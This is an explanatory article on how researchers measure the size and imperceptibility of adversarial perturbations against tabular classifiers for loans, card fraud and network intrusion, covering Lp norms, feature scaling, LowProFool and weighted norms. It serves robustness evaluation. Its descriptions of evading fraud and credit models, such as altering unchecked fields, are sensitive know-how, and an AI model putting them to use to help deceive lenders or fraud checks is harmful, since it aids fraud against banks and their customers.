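# Measuring attacker cost and imperceptibility for adversarial examples on tabular data

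## What is an adversarial example on tabular data, and why must its size be measured?

Banks, insurers and card networks keep much of their information as *tabular data*, which is data arranged in tables. Each row is a record, such as a loan application or card payment, and each column is a *feature* of that record, such as income, age or card type. Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns differ in meaning, type and units. A *classifier* is a program that has learned from past records how to sort new ones into classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", or "honest" and "fraudulent". Many classifiers compute a score and then apply a cut-off. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) uses $f(x)$ for the score of a record $x$. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the decision changes when it passes one half.

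Someone who dislikes the decision can try changing the record. An *evasion attack* alters an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier makes a wrong decision, without changing the model. The altered input is an *adversarial example*, and the difference between it and the original is the *perturbation*. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from *poisoning*, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model beforehand.

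The definition of an adversarial example must include a limit on the perturbation. Without one, a rejected applicant could submit a copy of a neighbour's successful application, and the classifier would approve it without revealing any fault. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness often cannot be falsified, or is trivially refuted, unless it states assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Researchers usually state the capabilities as a limit on the perturbation, which requires a unit of measurement.

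### Two attackers

*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank customer who applies for a loan and, when a model advises the bank to reject the application, fills in false information to get the loan. The customer is the attacker. The classifier scores the application, and an expert at the bank may also read it. The applicant controls only part of the record. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), a study of peer-to-peer lending, lets the attacker change only annual income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit (mostly credit cards), the share of that credit in use, the purpose of the loan and the postal code.

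The card fraudster example comes from Kireev and colleagues. The record describes a payment by its amount, the type of device that sent it, the domain of the buyer's email address and the type of card. The fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to pass as an honest one, and can send it from a different device, register a new email address or obtain another card. They can change the amount too, but that is also what they stand to gain. They submit the payment itself, and we assume that software alone decides whether it goes through, so no person looks at it.

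Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's structure and its training data. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

### From a record to a row of numbers

Measuring a perturbation means subtracting one record from another, but subtraction isn't defined for categories such as "Android phone" and "iPhone". The people who build a classifier therefore first turn every record into a row of numbers, and how they do this affects every distance computed afterwards.

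For numerical features the common step is *scaling*. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value in the column and divides by the column's range:

$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

In the data that Niewzwaag and colleagues used, loans run from 500 to 40,000 dollars and interest rates from 5.32 to 30.99 percent. Scaling maps both ranges to the interval from 0 to 1, so a loan of 20,250 dollars becomes 0.5. Dollars and percentages are then comparable, because a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the range in either column. Scaling does not determine whether that change is equally serious in both columns.

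*One-hot encoding* is the usual way to turn a category into numbers. It writes the category as a row of zeros with a single one in the position of the chosen value. If a loan's purpose can be car, home improvement or wedding, a car loan becomes (1, 0, 0) and a home-improvement loan becomes (0, 1, 0). Numbering the purposes 1, 2 and 3 would be shorter, but it would put weddings twice as far from cars as home improvement is, and that difference has no meaning.

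Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) note in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that a switch from one category to another changes exactly two positions. Most rows of numbers do not represent a category. An attack designed for images, which changes every number a little, will readily turn (1, 0, 0), a car loan, into something like (0.9, 0.1, 0), which is not a category. Silva and colleagues reject any block that contains a value other than 0 or 1, more than one 1, or no 1. A block of zeros can occur in legitimate data if whoever prepared the table left out the column for that category, but their software rejects it anyway because an attack method cannot distinguish such a zero from any other.

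### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Once both records are rows of numbers, the perturbation is a row of numbers too. Write it $r = x' - x$, where $x$ is the original and $x'$ the altered record. The standard measures of its size are the *Lp norms*, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

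Setting $p = 1$ adds up the absolute changes, and $p = 2$ gives the straight-line length. By convention, the family also includes L0, the number of entries that changed, and L∞, the largest single change.

Suppose the loan applicant earns $50,000 but reports $56,000. Debt payments stay the same, so the debt-to-income ratio must fall from 20 percent to about 18. If the income column ranges from $0 to $200,000 and the ratio column from 0 to 50 percent, the scaled changes are +0.03 for income and −0.04 for the ratio. If the applicant also relabels the car loan as home improvement, one loan-purpose column changes by −1 and another by +1.

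| Norm | What it measures | Income and ratio only | With the new purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.07 | 2.07 |
| L2 | straight-line length | 0.05 | 1.42 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.04 | 1 |

The relabelling makes the perturbation 28 times as long under the L2 norm. This increase comes entirely from the encoding, not from how the bank regards home improvement, and it illustrates a problem with using Lp norms on mixed features.

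### One bound, three jobs

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture and searched for the smallest perturbation, in the L2 norm, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found that the perturbation could be too slight to see. The definition that grew out of this work, in the form Ballet and colleagues give it, has two conditions:

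$$f(x + r) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|r\|_p < \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the final decision, no longer the score. The perturbation changes the decision while its norm stays below a small number ε, the attacker's *budget*. With the L∞ norm, for example, the attacker may alter every pixel in an image, but none by more than ε. Some definitions require the new decision to differ from the true label, and some count only inputs that the classifier originally got right. An evaluator can fix ε and measure how much damage an attacker does within it, or look for the smallest perturbation that flips each decision and report the average size.

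Researchers on images use this one bound for three jobs at once.

In images, keeping a perturbation small hides it from people. Szegedy and colleagues called their perturbations imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner relied on earlier work suggesting that Lp norms reasonably approximate how different two pictures look to people, but they noted that no metric matches human perception perfectly.

Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that a small perturbation cannot change what object a picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. If the classifier's answer changes, experimenters can therefore count the new answer as wrong without labelling the altered picture again.

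A bound on the size of the perturbation limits what the attacker can do. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) assigns each input a set of allowed perturbations that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary", typically everything within ε of the original. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the norm used for such limits as either a surrogate for human perception or "some arbitrary limitation on adversarial capabilities".

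For images, a small enough ε does all three jobs tolerably well. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, attributes this to the fact that every pixel is a number of the same kind in the same fixed range, and small changes in intensity leave a picture that looks much the same and shows the same thing. But ε is still an imperfect measure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observes that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm. It also describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the video to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers can see the cropping but don't care as long as they can watch the fight, so even for images, an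 attacker may need to preserve the content without needing to hide the change.

### How the jobs come apart on a table

Silva and colleagues state that the similarity measures used to constrain image perturbations do not transfer to tables.

A small perturbation to tabular data can change the correct label, which the image definition of an adversarial example assumes cannot happen. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan record in which employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, the fewest possible, yet a bank would probably be right to reject the new record. If the classifier switches from approval to rejection, it has made no mistake.

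The reverse change, the one an attacker would want, raises a further difficulty. A photograph's correct label depends on what the picture shows, but the correct decision on a loan depends on the person the record describes. If a jobless applicant falsely writes "employed", the chance of repayment is unchanged, and approving the loan because of the lie is an error. If the applicant has actually found a job, the same edit makes the record true, and approval may be correct. The perturbation is identical in both cases, so no distance between rows of numbers can distinguish them. Kireev and colleagues avoid the question by not requiring the correct answer to stay the same. They count an altered record as a threat if an attacker can submit it, can afford it and gets the desired decision.

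On tabular data, a norm also fails to capture what the attacker can do. Carlini and colleagues note that evaluations on images commonly assume the attacker can manipulate the model's inputs directly, pixel by pixel, but a card fraudster can't edit a record that way. Changing the device type takes a piece of software, while changing the card type takes another card. Each change switches one category and so alters two positions in the encoded record. All four norms therefore give the two changes the same size, though one costs far more than the other. Raising the amount from 200 to 2,000 dollars may be a large move in the norm but very easy to make. Some changes are impossible at any distance, such as a payment of a negative amount, or, for the loan applicant, a rewritten credit history if the bank gets that history from somebody else. The *feasible set* is all the altered records that an attacker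 could actually submit, starting from a given one. Its shape depends on what people can do in the world, and there is no reason to expect it to be a ball of radius ε.

Whether a change is hidden depends on who is looking. Almost anyone can say what a photograph shows and whether it looks tampered with. Judging a loan application takes expertise, and Ballet and colleagues suppose that the expert concentrates on a few features, such as income, and hardly glances at the rest. If so, a big change in a neglected column can be less noticeable than a small one in income. For the card payment, Kireev and colleagues doubt that "imperceptible" means anything, since nobody is perceiving a change from 200 to 201 dollars or from an Android phone to an iPhone.

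Even where someone inspects the input, they usually have no original to compare it with. The loan officer receives the altered application and never sees the truthful one. Gilmer and colleagues separate an *indistinguishable* perturbation, which a person cannot tell from the starting point, from a *non-suspicious* input, which only has to look real. The loan applicant needs the second. *Plausibility*, in this sense, is a property of the altered record alone, and the record's distance from an original that the bank does not hold is at best indirect evidence of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that an income that fits badly with the applicant's stated employment could raise a flag, however little it has changed. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) treats imperceptibility largely as a statistical matter, on the grounds that altered records which break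 the patterns of the dataset become detectable as anomalies. An automatic filter could do that checking instead of a person, for card payments as easily as for loans.

Ballet and colleagues hold that the attack on the bank succeeds only if it is imperceptible. Kireev and colleagues argue that the main constraint on tabular data should be what the attack costs the attacker, whether or not anyone could notice it. They disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. The first is an applicant whose form an expert may read, and the second is a fraudster whose payment passes only through software. A value of ε that is sensible for the applicant can be irrelevant to the fraudster, so a bound on changes to tabular data means little until its author says which of the three purposes it serves.

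## Why do Lp norms fail on mixed features?

An Lp norm is a reasonable measure of a perturbation if a change of 0.1 means about the same thing in every feature. This is roughly true of pixels but not of the fields in a loan record. Better scaling removes the errors that come from how people prepare the data, but other errors remain under any scaling.

### Doubts from image research

Lp norms had problems before anyone applied them to tables. Two images can look alike and still be far apart in an Lp norm, as with the picture shifted by one pixel. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested whether images that are close in a norm also look alike.

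Researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small pictures, with ten possible answers. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, made to fool a neural network. The rest saw pictures altered to mislead people as well as the network. These were about as far from the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples were. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

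| Size of the perturbation | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: just under 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (objects and animals) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 (objects and animals) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test in the last column, a team member deliberately edited 75 digits by hand. The experiment therefore shows what a norm bound permits, and Sharif and colleagues say that the adversarial examples in earlier papers may still have been imperceptible. They also accept that a tighter bound might make it impossible to fool people, though it might also rule out the attacks that work.

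*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) reports a similar problem with handwritten digits. Under L0, L1 and L2, some pictures of different digits are closer together than a picture of a digit and a noisy copy of it. Ballet and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues before proposing their own measure for tables, a norm that weights each feature by its importance.

### Units and scales

Tabular features, unlike pixels, often have different units. In a loan record, for example, the unit used for income determines whether an Lp norm treats raising income by $1,000 as a larger change than raising age by one year.

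| Income recorded in | Income change | Age change | L2 length of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000.0005 |
| thousands of dollars | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| tens of thousands of dollars | 0.1 | 1 | 1.005 |

The applicant is the same in every row, but an algorithm that searches for the smallest perturbation will avoid changing income in the first row and will change income rather than age in the last.

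Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* that very different feature scales compromise L1, L2 and L∞, and they criticise Ballet and colleagues for evaluating perturbations with L2. They prefer L0, the number of changed features, partly because the features describe tangible facts, such as a salary, so an attacker would like to change as few as possible. L0 is the same in any unit, but it counts a $1 change to a salary the same as a $100,000 change. It also counts a change of category twice under one-hot encoding, unless the evaluator counts changes in the original columns.

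Scaling the columns removes the dependence on units. Min-max scaling, for example, gives the same result for dollars and for thousands of dollars, because the unit cancels in the division. But it makes the result depend on extreme values. In the earlier example, incomes ran from $0 to $200,000, and the applicant's false $6,000 became a change of 0.03. If one customer with an income of $10 million is added to the table, the range becomes fifty times as wide and the same $6,000 becomes a change of 0.0006. The L2 length of the whole perturbation, which includes a change of −0.04 in the debt-to-income ratio, falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and almost all of the remaining length comes from the ratio.

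The effect on the perturbation budget is worse. Because of one rich customer, an L∞ bound of 0.05 now lets every applicant misstate their income by up to $500,000, instead of $10,000.

The usual alternative is *standardisation*, which subtracts a column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. Suppose that 10,000 customers have a mean income of $60,000 with a standard deviation of $30,000. The newcomer with $10 million raises the standard deviation to about $104,000, which distorts the scale by a factor of 3.5 rather than 50. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) standardises the numerical columns of a credit dataset, optionally cutting off each column at its 1st and 99th percentiles first to limit the effect of most outliers.

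The same Lp budget can be larger on one table than on another, relative to the ordinary spread of the data. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) ran one attack with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on several datasets and computed an index that divides each numerical change by that feature's standard deviation. Against the same type of model, the index was 2.5 on Adult, a table of US census records, and 1.1 on German Credit, a table of loan applicants.

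### Categories under a shared bound

Every one-hot switch has the same size as the relabelling of the car loan: 2 in L0 and L1, √2 (about 1.41) in L2, and 1 in L∞. If education is one-hot encoded, the step from secondary school to some college is as long as the step from secondary school to a doctorate. Flipping a yes/no answer has L2 length 1 if the answer occupies one column of zeros and ones, but 1.41 if it occupies two, so the distance also depends on how the person preparing the table encodes the answer.

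These fixed lengths are also large compared with ordinary numerical changes. On min-max scaled data, an attacker needs an L2 budget of at least 1.41 to switch one category. The same budget lets the attacker move two numerical features across their full ranges, for instance income from $0 to $200,000 and the debt-to-income ratio from 0 to 50 percent. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* notes that an attack algorithm must therefore either severely restrict category changes or allow disproportionately large perturbations.

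No single L∞ budget works for both numeric and categorical features. If ages in a table run from 17 to 90 and are min-max scaled, a budget of 0.3 is 21.9 years, so a 30-year-old may become 51. The same budget permits no valid change to a 0/1 feature, which can only change by 1. Rounding to the largest entry doesn't help, because a car loan encoded as (1, 0, 0) can get no further than (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which still rounds to a car loan. If only exact categories count, switching one requires a budget of at least 1, which also lets every min-max scaled number move anywhere in its range.

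He and colleagues tested two attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3, and on all three of their mixed datasets the attacks changed almost nothing except the numerical features. The experiments covered three kinds of model and five datasets, of which three mix numbers and categories: Adult, German Credit and COMPAS (a table of criminal defendants). One attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), moves every entry by the full budget in the direction that increases the model's error. The other, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes several smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each. Both worked well, and on Adult about 85 percent of the altered records misled logistic regression, a simple linear model. Adult has four numerical and eight categorical features, and FGSM altered 3.7 features per record on average.

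He and colleagues also checked whether attacks changed features they should leave alone, such as race, sex and marital status. FGSM and PGD never did, although nothing in either method protects those columns. He and colleagues concluded that the two attacks were incapable of changing these features because they were one-hot encoded categories. DeepFool, which looks for the shortest L2 perturbation and has no fixed budget, did change them. Against a neural network on Adult, it altered race in 648 of 6,513 records, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. An auditor who ran only FGSM with a budget of 0.3 would find no attack that changes race, and might wrongly conclude that changing race could not alter the model's decisions.

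### Direction and combination

A norm depends only on the absolute size of each change, so it treats a rise and an equal fall the same, even though their costs to an attacker can differ greatly. Lowering a credit card balance by $5,000 requires $5,000 to pay it down, while raising it by that amount only requires making purchases. Changes of category have the same problem, because a norm assigns the same distance to switching from an old phone to a new one as to switching back. Kireev and colleagues therefore do not require the cost of a change to equal the cost of its reverse.

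Because Lp norms ignore the sign of each change, they also can't distinguish consistent changes from inconsistent ones. The loan applicant who overstated income by 0.03 had to lower the debt-to-income ratio by 0.04, because the debt payments stayed the same. A careless attacker might raise both values by those amounts instead. The L2 norm would still be 0.05, but the record would be inconsistent, because a higher income with the same debt payments can't produce a higher ratio.

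He et al. found an example in the COMPAS data. The original record described an 80-year-old man with no prior offences, whom the model did not rate as high risk. DeepFool, a method designed to keep the perturbation short, turned him into an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences and changed his race, but left his age group at "greater than 45". The model then rated him as high risk, which is a reasonable rating for an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences.

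### What a better scaling can repair

Scaling completely fixes the problem of units, and clipping extreme values or using percentiles fixes most of the problem of outliers. Scaling can also give each column its own limit, because multiplying a column by a constant before computing the norm changes how far its original values can move within the bound. If 22 years is too large a change in age, the evaluator can stretch the age column until the bound corresponds to two years. If the bound should permit a change of loan purpose, the evaluator can shrink the columns that encode it to 0.3, so that a switch exactly meets the bound.

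Someone has to choose the scaling constants. Shrinking the loan-purpose columns to 0.3 means deciding how many dollars of false income count as much as a false loan purpose, and neither the data nor the mathematics of norms determines that amount. Measures that use feature importance or money are attempts to find a basis for these constants.

Even ideal scaling constants leave some failures. A feature with five categories has ten pairs of categories, and an evaluator may want a different distance for each pair, but the encoding has only five columns and so only five constants to adjust. Whatever the constants are, switching from one category to another has the same length as switching back, and a rise in a numerical feature has the same length as an equal fall. Scaling also treats each column separately, so it cannot make a contradictory combination of changes longer than a consistent one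 of the same size. That requires a distance that accounts for correlations between columns, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

Scaling also does not prevent a gradient attack from producing fractional values that match no category, so another rule must assign each categorical feature a single category.

### Why researchers still use norms

Despite these problems, most attack studies still use Lp norms. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 34 of the 53 studies they reviewed used an Lp norm as an attack objective. Another 12 reported norms when evaluating their adversarial examples, without discussing what they implied about plausibility.

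Convenience explains a good part of this. Goodfellow notes that norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically. Gradient attacks in particular need a quick way to get back inside the budget after each step, and for a norm this *projection* is trivial. With L∞, the algorithm cuts off each change separately:

$$r_i \leftarrow \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, r_i))$$

Lp budgets are easy to enforce during an attack. With L∞ and a budget of 0.05, if a step brings the change in income to 0.06, the algorithm reduces it to 0.05 and leaves the other columns as they are. With L2, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. There is usually no such simple correction when the budget is based on a list of prices for changing phones, cards and email addresses. Most gradient attacks on tables were also adapted from attacks on images (13 of 19, by Dyrmishi and colleagues' count),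 and norms fit the methods they inherited.

Norms also let two teams compare success rates if they attack the same model on the same prepared data with the same ε. The rates are not comparable if one team standardises the columns and the other uses min-max scaling. In the bank example, where the standard deviation is $30,000 and the range is $200,000, a budget of 0.05 allows a lie of $1,500 under standardisation and $10,000 under min-max scaling.

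The third reason is that norms have no standard alternative, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, so a researcher who gives them up also gives up easy comparison with most earlier work. This is a fair reason to report a norm, but a weaker one for choosing a particular budget. Kireev and colleagues observe that choosing an acceptable perturbation size requires domain knowledge, so researchers who use a norm still have to find out what attackers can do.

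Baviskar's study shows how easily a budget can be copied from one paper to the next. It lets every changeable feature move by up to 0.05 standard deviations, while locking some fields and keeping the others within valid ranges. Under these rules, FGSM lowers the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, from 0.735 to 0.658, where 0.5 would be chance. Such a substantial loss from so small a change suggests a fragile model, but Baviskar justifies the budget by its consistency with earlier work, not by evidence about what borrowers can misreport.

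### Large budgets and random noise

A budget can also be so large that even a crude attack succeeds. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. Tabular foundation models are pretrained to make predictions from tables, and they classify new rows by using labelled rows as context, without further training. Nassiri and colleagues attacked two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, along with XGBoost, a conventional method that builds many decision trees from the data at hand.

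The task was to recognise malicious network traffic in two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. After cleaning, these had 75 and 114 features, all numerical, so the problem with categories did not arise. In each of five trials, the models received 2,000 labelled rows and were tested on 1,000 others. The attacker was assumed to see the model's output probabilities but not its inner workings. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate those outputs, ran 50 steps of a PGD variant against the imitation, and submitted the altered rows to the real model. They used L∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 on standardised features.

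For each budget, they also drew a random change between −ε and ε for every feature. They then took the share of decisions the attack flipped and subtracted the share this noise flipped, counting only rows the model had originally classified correctly. A difference near zero means the attack did no better than noise.

| Model | Gap on CIC-IDS2017 | Gap on N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20 (its largest) | 0.543 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) |
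| TabICL | 0.351 at ε = 0.05, 0.006 at ε = 0.50 | 0.001 at ε = 0.05, 0.514 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30 (its largest) | 0.520 at ε = 0.10 (its largest) |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack flipped many of TabICL's decisions at the largest budget, but random noise flipped almost as many. Nassiri and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to perturbation rather than an achievement of the attack, a distinction the success rate alone would have hidden. Correcting for noise can make a large difference even where the attack was clearly better than noise. On N-BaIoT at ε = 0.50, the attack flipped 64.7 percent of XGBoost's decisions, and noise flipped 26.1 percent.

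The useful budget differed between the two tables, although the model was the same and the researchers had standardised both tables in the same way. On N-BaIoT, attacks on TabICL had no advantage over noise at 0.05 and a very large one at 0.50, the opposite of the pattern on the other table.

A weakness of the comparison is that noise and attack have equal budgets only in L∞. A perturbation that uses the full 0.50 in all 75 features of CIC-IDS2017 has an L2 length of 4.3, whereas uniform random noise with the same bound typically has a length of about 2.5. Goodfellow noted that an L∞ limit allows relatively large perturbations in the other norms. Some of the attack's advantage over noise may therefore come from its greater length rather than its better direction. A second control with noise of equal L2 length would separate these effects.

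Nassiri and colleagues allowed every retained feature to change. They kept each value within the range observed in the attacked sample, but enforced no rules about which features an attacker controls, what type of value each must have, or how the features depend on one another. They therefore describe their results as a vulnerability in "model space" and do not claim that anyone could generate the corresponding network traffic. They add that the largest budgets, especially 0.50, may be unrealistic for some network features.

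## Can feature importance stand in for what an expert would notice?

A norm needs some outside basis for how much each column should count. Ballet and colleagues proposed using the attention of the expert who reads the application. They reasoned that an expert looks hardest at the features that matter most for the decision, so a lie about the number of pets an applicant owns would be harder to notice than a lie about salary. If that is right, a feature's importance indicates how noticeable a change to it would be.

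### Weighting the norm

Each feature $i$ gets a weight $v_i$, which is larger for more important features. The measure multiplies every change by its weight before taking the norm:

$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. This amounts to rescaling the columns, so the measure keeps the failures that no scaling can repair.

Suppose a bank's table has only two features, salary (from $0 to $200,000) and number of pets (from 0 to 10), both min-max scaled. The expert's weights are 0.9 for salary and 0.1 for pets. The bank's model computes a linear score in which going from 0 to 10 pets helps an applicant 27 percent as much as going from $0 to $200,000 in salary. The applicant needs to raise the score by 0.10 and considers two lies.

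| Lie | Scaled changes (salary, pets) | L2 norm | Weighted L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 more salary | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| $4,000 more salary and three more pets | (0.02, 0.30) | 0.30 | 0.035 |

Both perturbations are just large enough to change the model's prediction. The second is three times as large as the first in the ordinary norm, but less than half as large in the weighted norm.

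For a linear score, there is a formula for the best lie. If the score rises by $w_i$ per unit of feature $i$, then among all perturbations that raise it by a given amount, the one with the smallest weighted L2 norm satisfies

$$r_i \propto \frac{w_i}{v_i^2}.$$

With equal weights, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the score. If the weights are unequal, the attacker avoids the features the expert cares about, and the effect is strong because the weight is squared. In the example, the attacker does best by falsely reporting about 3.2 extra pets and $3,000 of extra salary.

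If the weights were equal to the model's own slopes, a lie about salary alone and a lie about pets alone would have the same weighted norm when each was just big enough to change the model's decision. Here the lie about pets has a smaller norm, because pets have 27 percent of salary's influence on the model but get only 11 percent of the attention that the expert gives to salary. The attack depends on this mismatch between the model and the expert.

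### LowProFool

Most models are not linear, so Ballet and colleagues search for a good perturbation step by step. Their attack, LowProFool, tries to minimise

$$L(x + r, t) + \lambda \|r \odot v\|_p.$$

Here $x$ is the original record and $t$ is the decision the applicant wants. The loss $L$ is large while the model is far from giving that decision. The number λ sets the trade-off: if it is too small, the attack makes needlessly noticeable changes, and if it is too large, the attack stays so close to the original that the decision may never flip. The algorithm works as follows:

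1. Start with no perturbation, $r = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which shows how a small change in each feature would affect it. The loss pushes the record towards approval, while the penalty pulls changes back, most strongly in features with large weights.
3. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the objective.
4. Clip the altered record so that every feature stays within its permitted range.
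5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Of all the records along the way that got the desired decision, return the one with the smallest weighted norm.

This is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires access to the model. Dyrmishi and colleagues classify it as an adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's attack on images, with the importance penalty as the main addition.

Ballet and colleagues weighted each feature by the absolute value of its Pearson correlation with the label. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship.

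*Boundary on the Table* (2025) compares attacks on a credit card approval dataset and lists a success rate of 96.8 percent for LowProFool against a neural network. A high success rate does not show that an expert would miss the changes. A low weighted norm does not show this either, because LowProFool minimises that norm. DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation in the ordinary L2 norm, so each attack should do better than the other on the measure it was designed to reduce.

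### Correlation in place of an expert

Ballet and colleagues used a formula to set the weights in their LowProFool experiments and did not consult an expert about them. Later descriptions tend to obscure this. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes LowProFool as minimising changes to features "deemed important by domain experts", and Dyrmishi and colleagues use nearly the same words. There are several reasons to doubt that the formula matches what a loan officer would notice.

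Pearson correlation can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose the youngest and oldest applicants often default while those in the middle rarely do. The correlation between age and default could then be close to zero, and LowProFool would treat a change to age as almost imperceptible, although any experienced loan officer would know that age matters. The same can happen with a feature that matters only in combination with another.

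A fixed weight also cannot reflect how surprising a particular value is. In the two-feature example, the largest possible lie about pets, changing none to ten, has a weighted norm of 0.1, the same as overstating salary by about $22,000. An officer who usually ignores the number of pets might still notice an application that lists ten.

The LowProFool experiments also left out categories with no natural order, for which a single correlation has no meaning. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) prepared the German Credit data in a similar way and kept only 12 of its 20 features. This preparation removes the purpose of the loan, which has no natural order. LowProFool therefore never has to measure a switch from "car" to "home improvement", and the model it attacks has less information than a bank's model would.

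A better test would use one source of feature weights to build the attack and another to score it. For example, loan officers could rank the features, and researchers could measure whether correlation-weighted attacks avoid the top-ranked ones. Showing the officers the altered applications would be an even better test.

### Fields that operators check

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, distinguish how much a feature matters to the model from whether a person looks at it, two things that LowProFool combines. They study fraud detection, where staff inspect some of the risky transactions, and define an imperceptible attack as one that passes the fraud check unnoticed.

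Their custom norm uses two numbers for each feature. The first, $h$, is 1 if operators check the feature and 0 if they don't. The second, $v$, is the feature's importance to the model. With $r$ for the perturbation, the norm is

$$n = \left\| r \odot \big(\alpha h + \beta[(1-h)(1-v) + hv]\big) \right\|_\gamma,$$

where α and β lie between 0 and 1 and γ selects an ordinary norm, such as L2. The expression in the outer brackets is the feature's weight. For a checked feature it equals $\alpha + \beta v$, and for an unchecked one it equals $\beta(1 - v)$. With α and β both set to 0.5, the weights look like this:

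| | Important to the model (v = 0.9) | Unimportant to the model (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators check it | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Operators don't check it | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The features with the lowest weights are those that influence the model but nobody checks, like the pets in the example. Unchecked features that barely influence the model get a much higher weight, although nobody would notice a change to them. Cartella and colleagues penalise these changes because they would help the attack little. The weights are useful for guiding a search, but they no longer purely measure what people notice.

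The published experiment used German Credit, which has 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky ones as frauds. The researchers assumed that operators check 10 of the 20 features, including the loan's purpose and amount, and that an attacker cannot change credit history, age, "personal status and sex", or other debtors and guarantors. One-hot encoding turned the 20 features into 61 columns, so this test, unlike LowProFool's, included unordered categories.

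Cartella and colleagues attacked an XGBoost model, which has no useful gradient, so they adapted three attacks that need only the model's outputs. The Boundary attack starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it towards the original while the model still accepts it. HopSkipJump does much the same but estimates the direction of the decision boundary to take better steps. ZOO estimates gradients by making small changes to the input and observing how the model's scores change. All three came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that now also includes LowProFool.

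The unmodified attacks failed on every record. They use a cut-off of 0.5, but the researchers had tuned this model to reject any application with a risk score above 0.192. The attacks therefore stopped at records that scored below 0.5 but that the model still rejected. Once the researchers gave each attack the correct threshold, and gave ZOO a loss function based on it, all three succeeded on all 82 applications in the test set that the model had correctly rejected as risky.

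However, 47.6 percent of the values altered by Boundary were impossible, as were 87.0 percent for HopSkipJump and 1.6 percent for ZOO. The next version of the attacks corrected values during the search, for example by rounding whole-number features and leaving a single 1 in each one-hot block. This eliminated the impossible values without reducing the success rate. Cartella and colleagues then added the custom norm, and later banned changes to the four fixed features. The table gives totals over the 82 applications, and every attack in it succeeded every time.

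| Attack | Checked fields changed, standard norm | Checked fields changed, custom norm | Checked fields changed, custom norm and ban | Fixed fields changed before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 | 63 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 | 159 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 | 37 |

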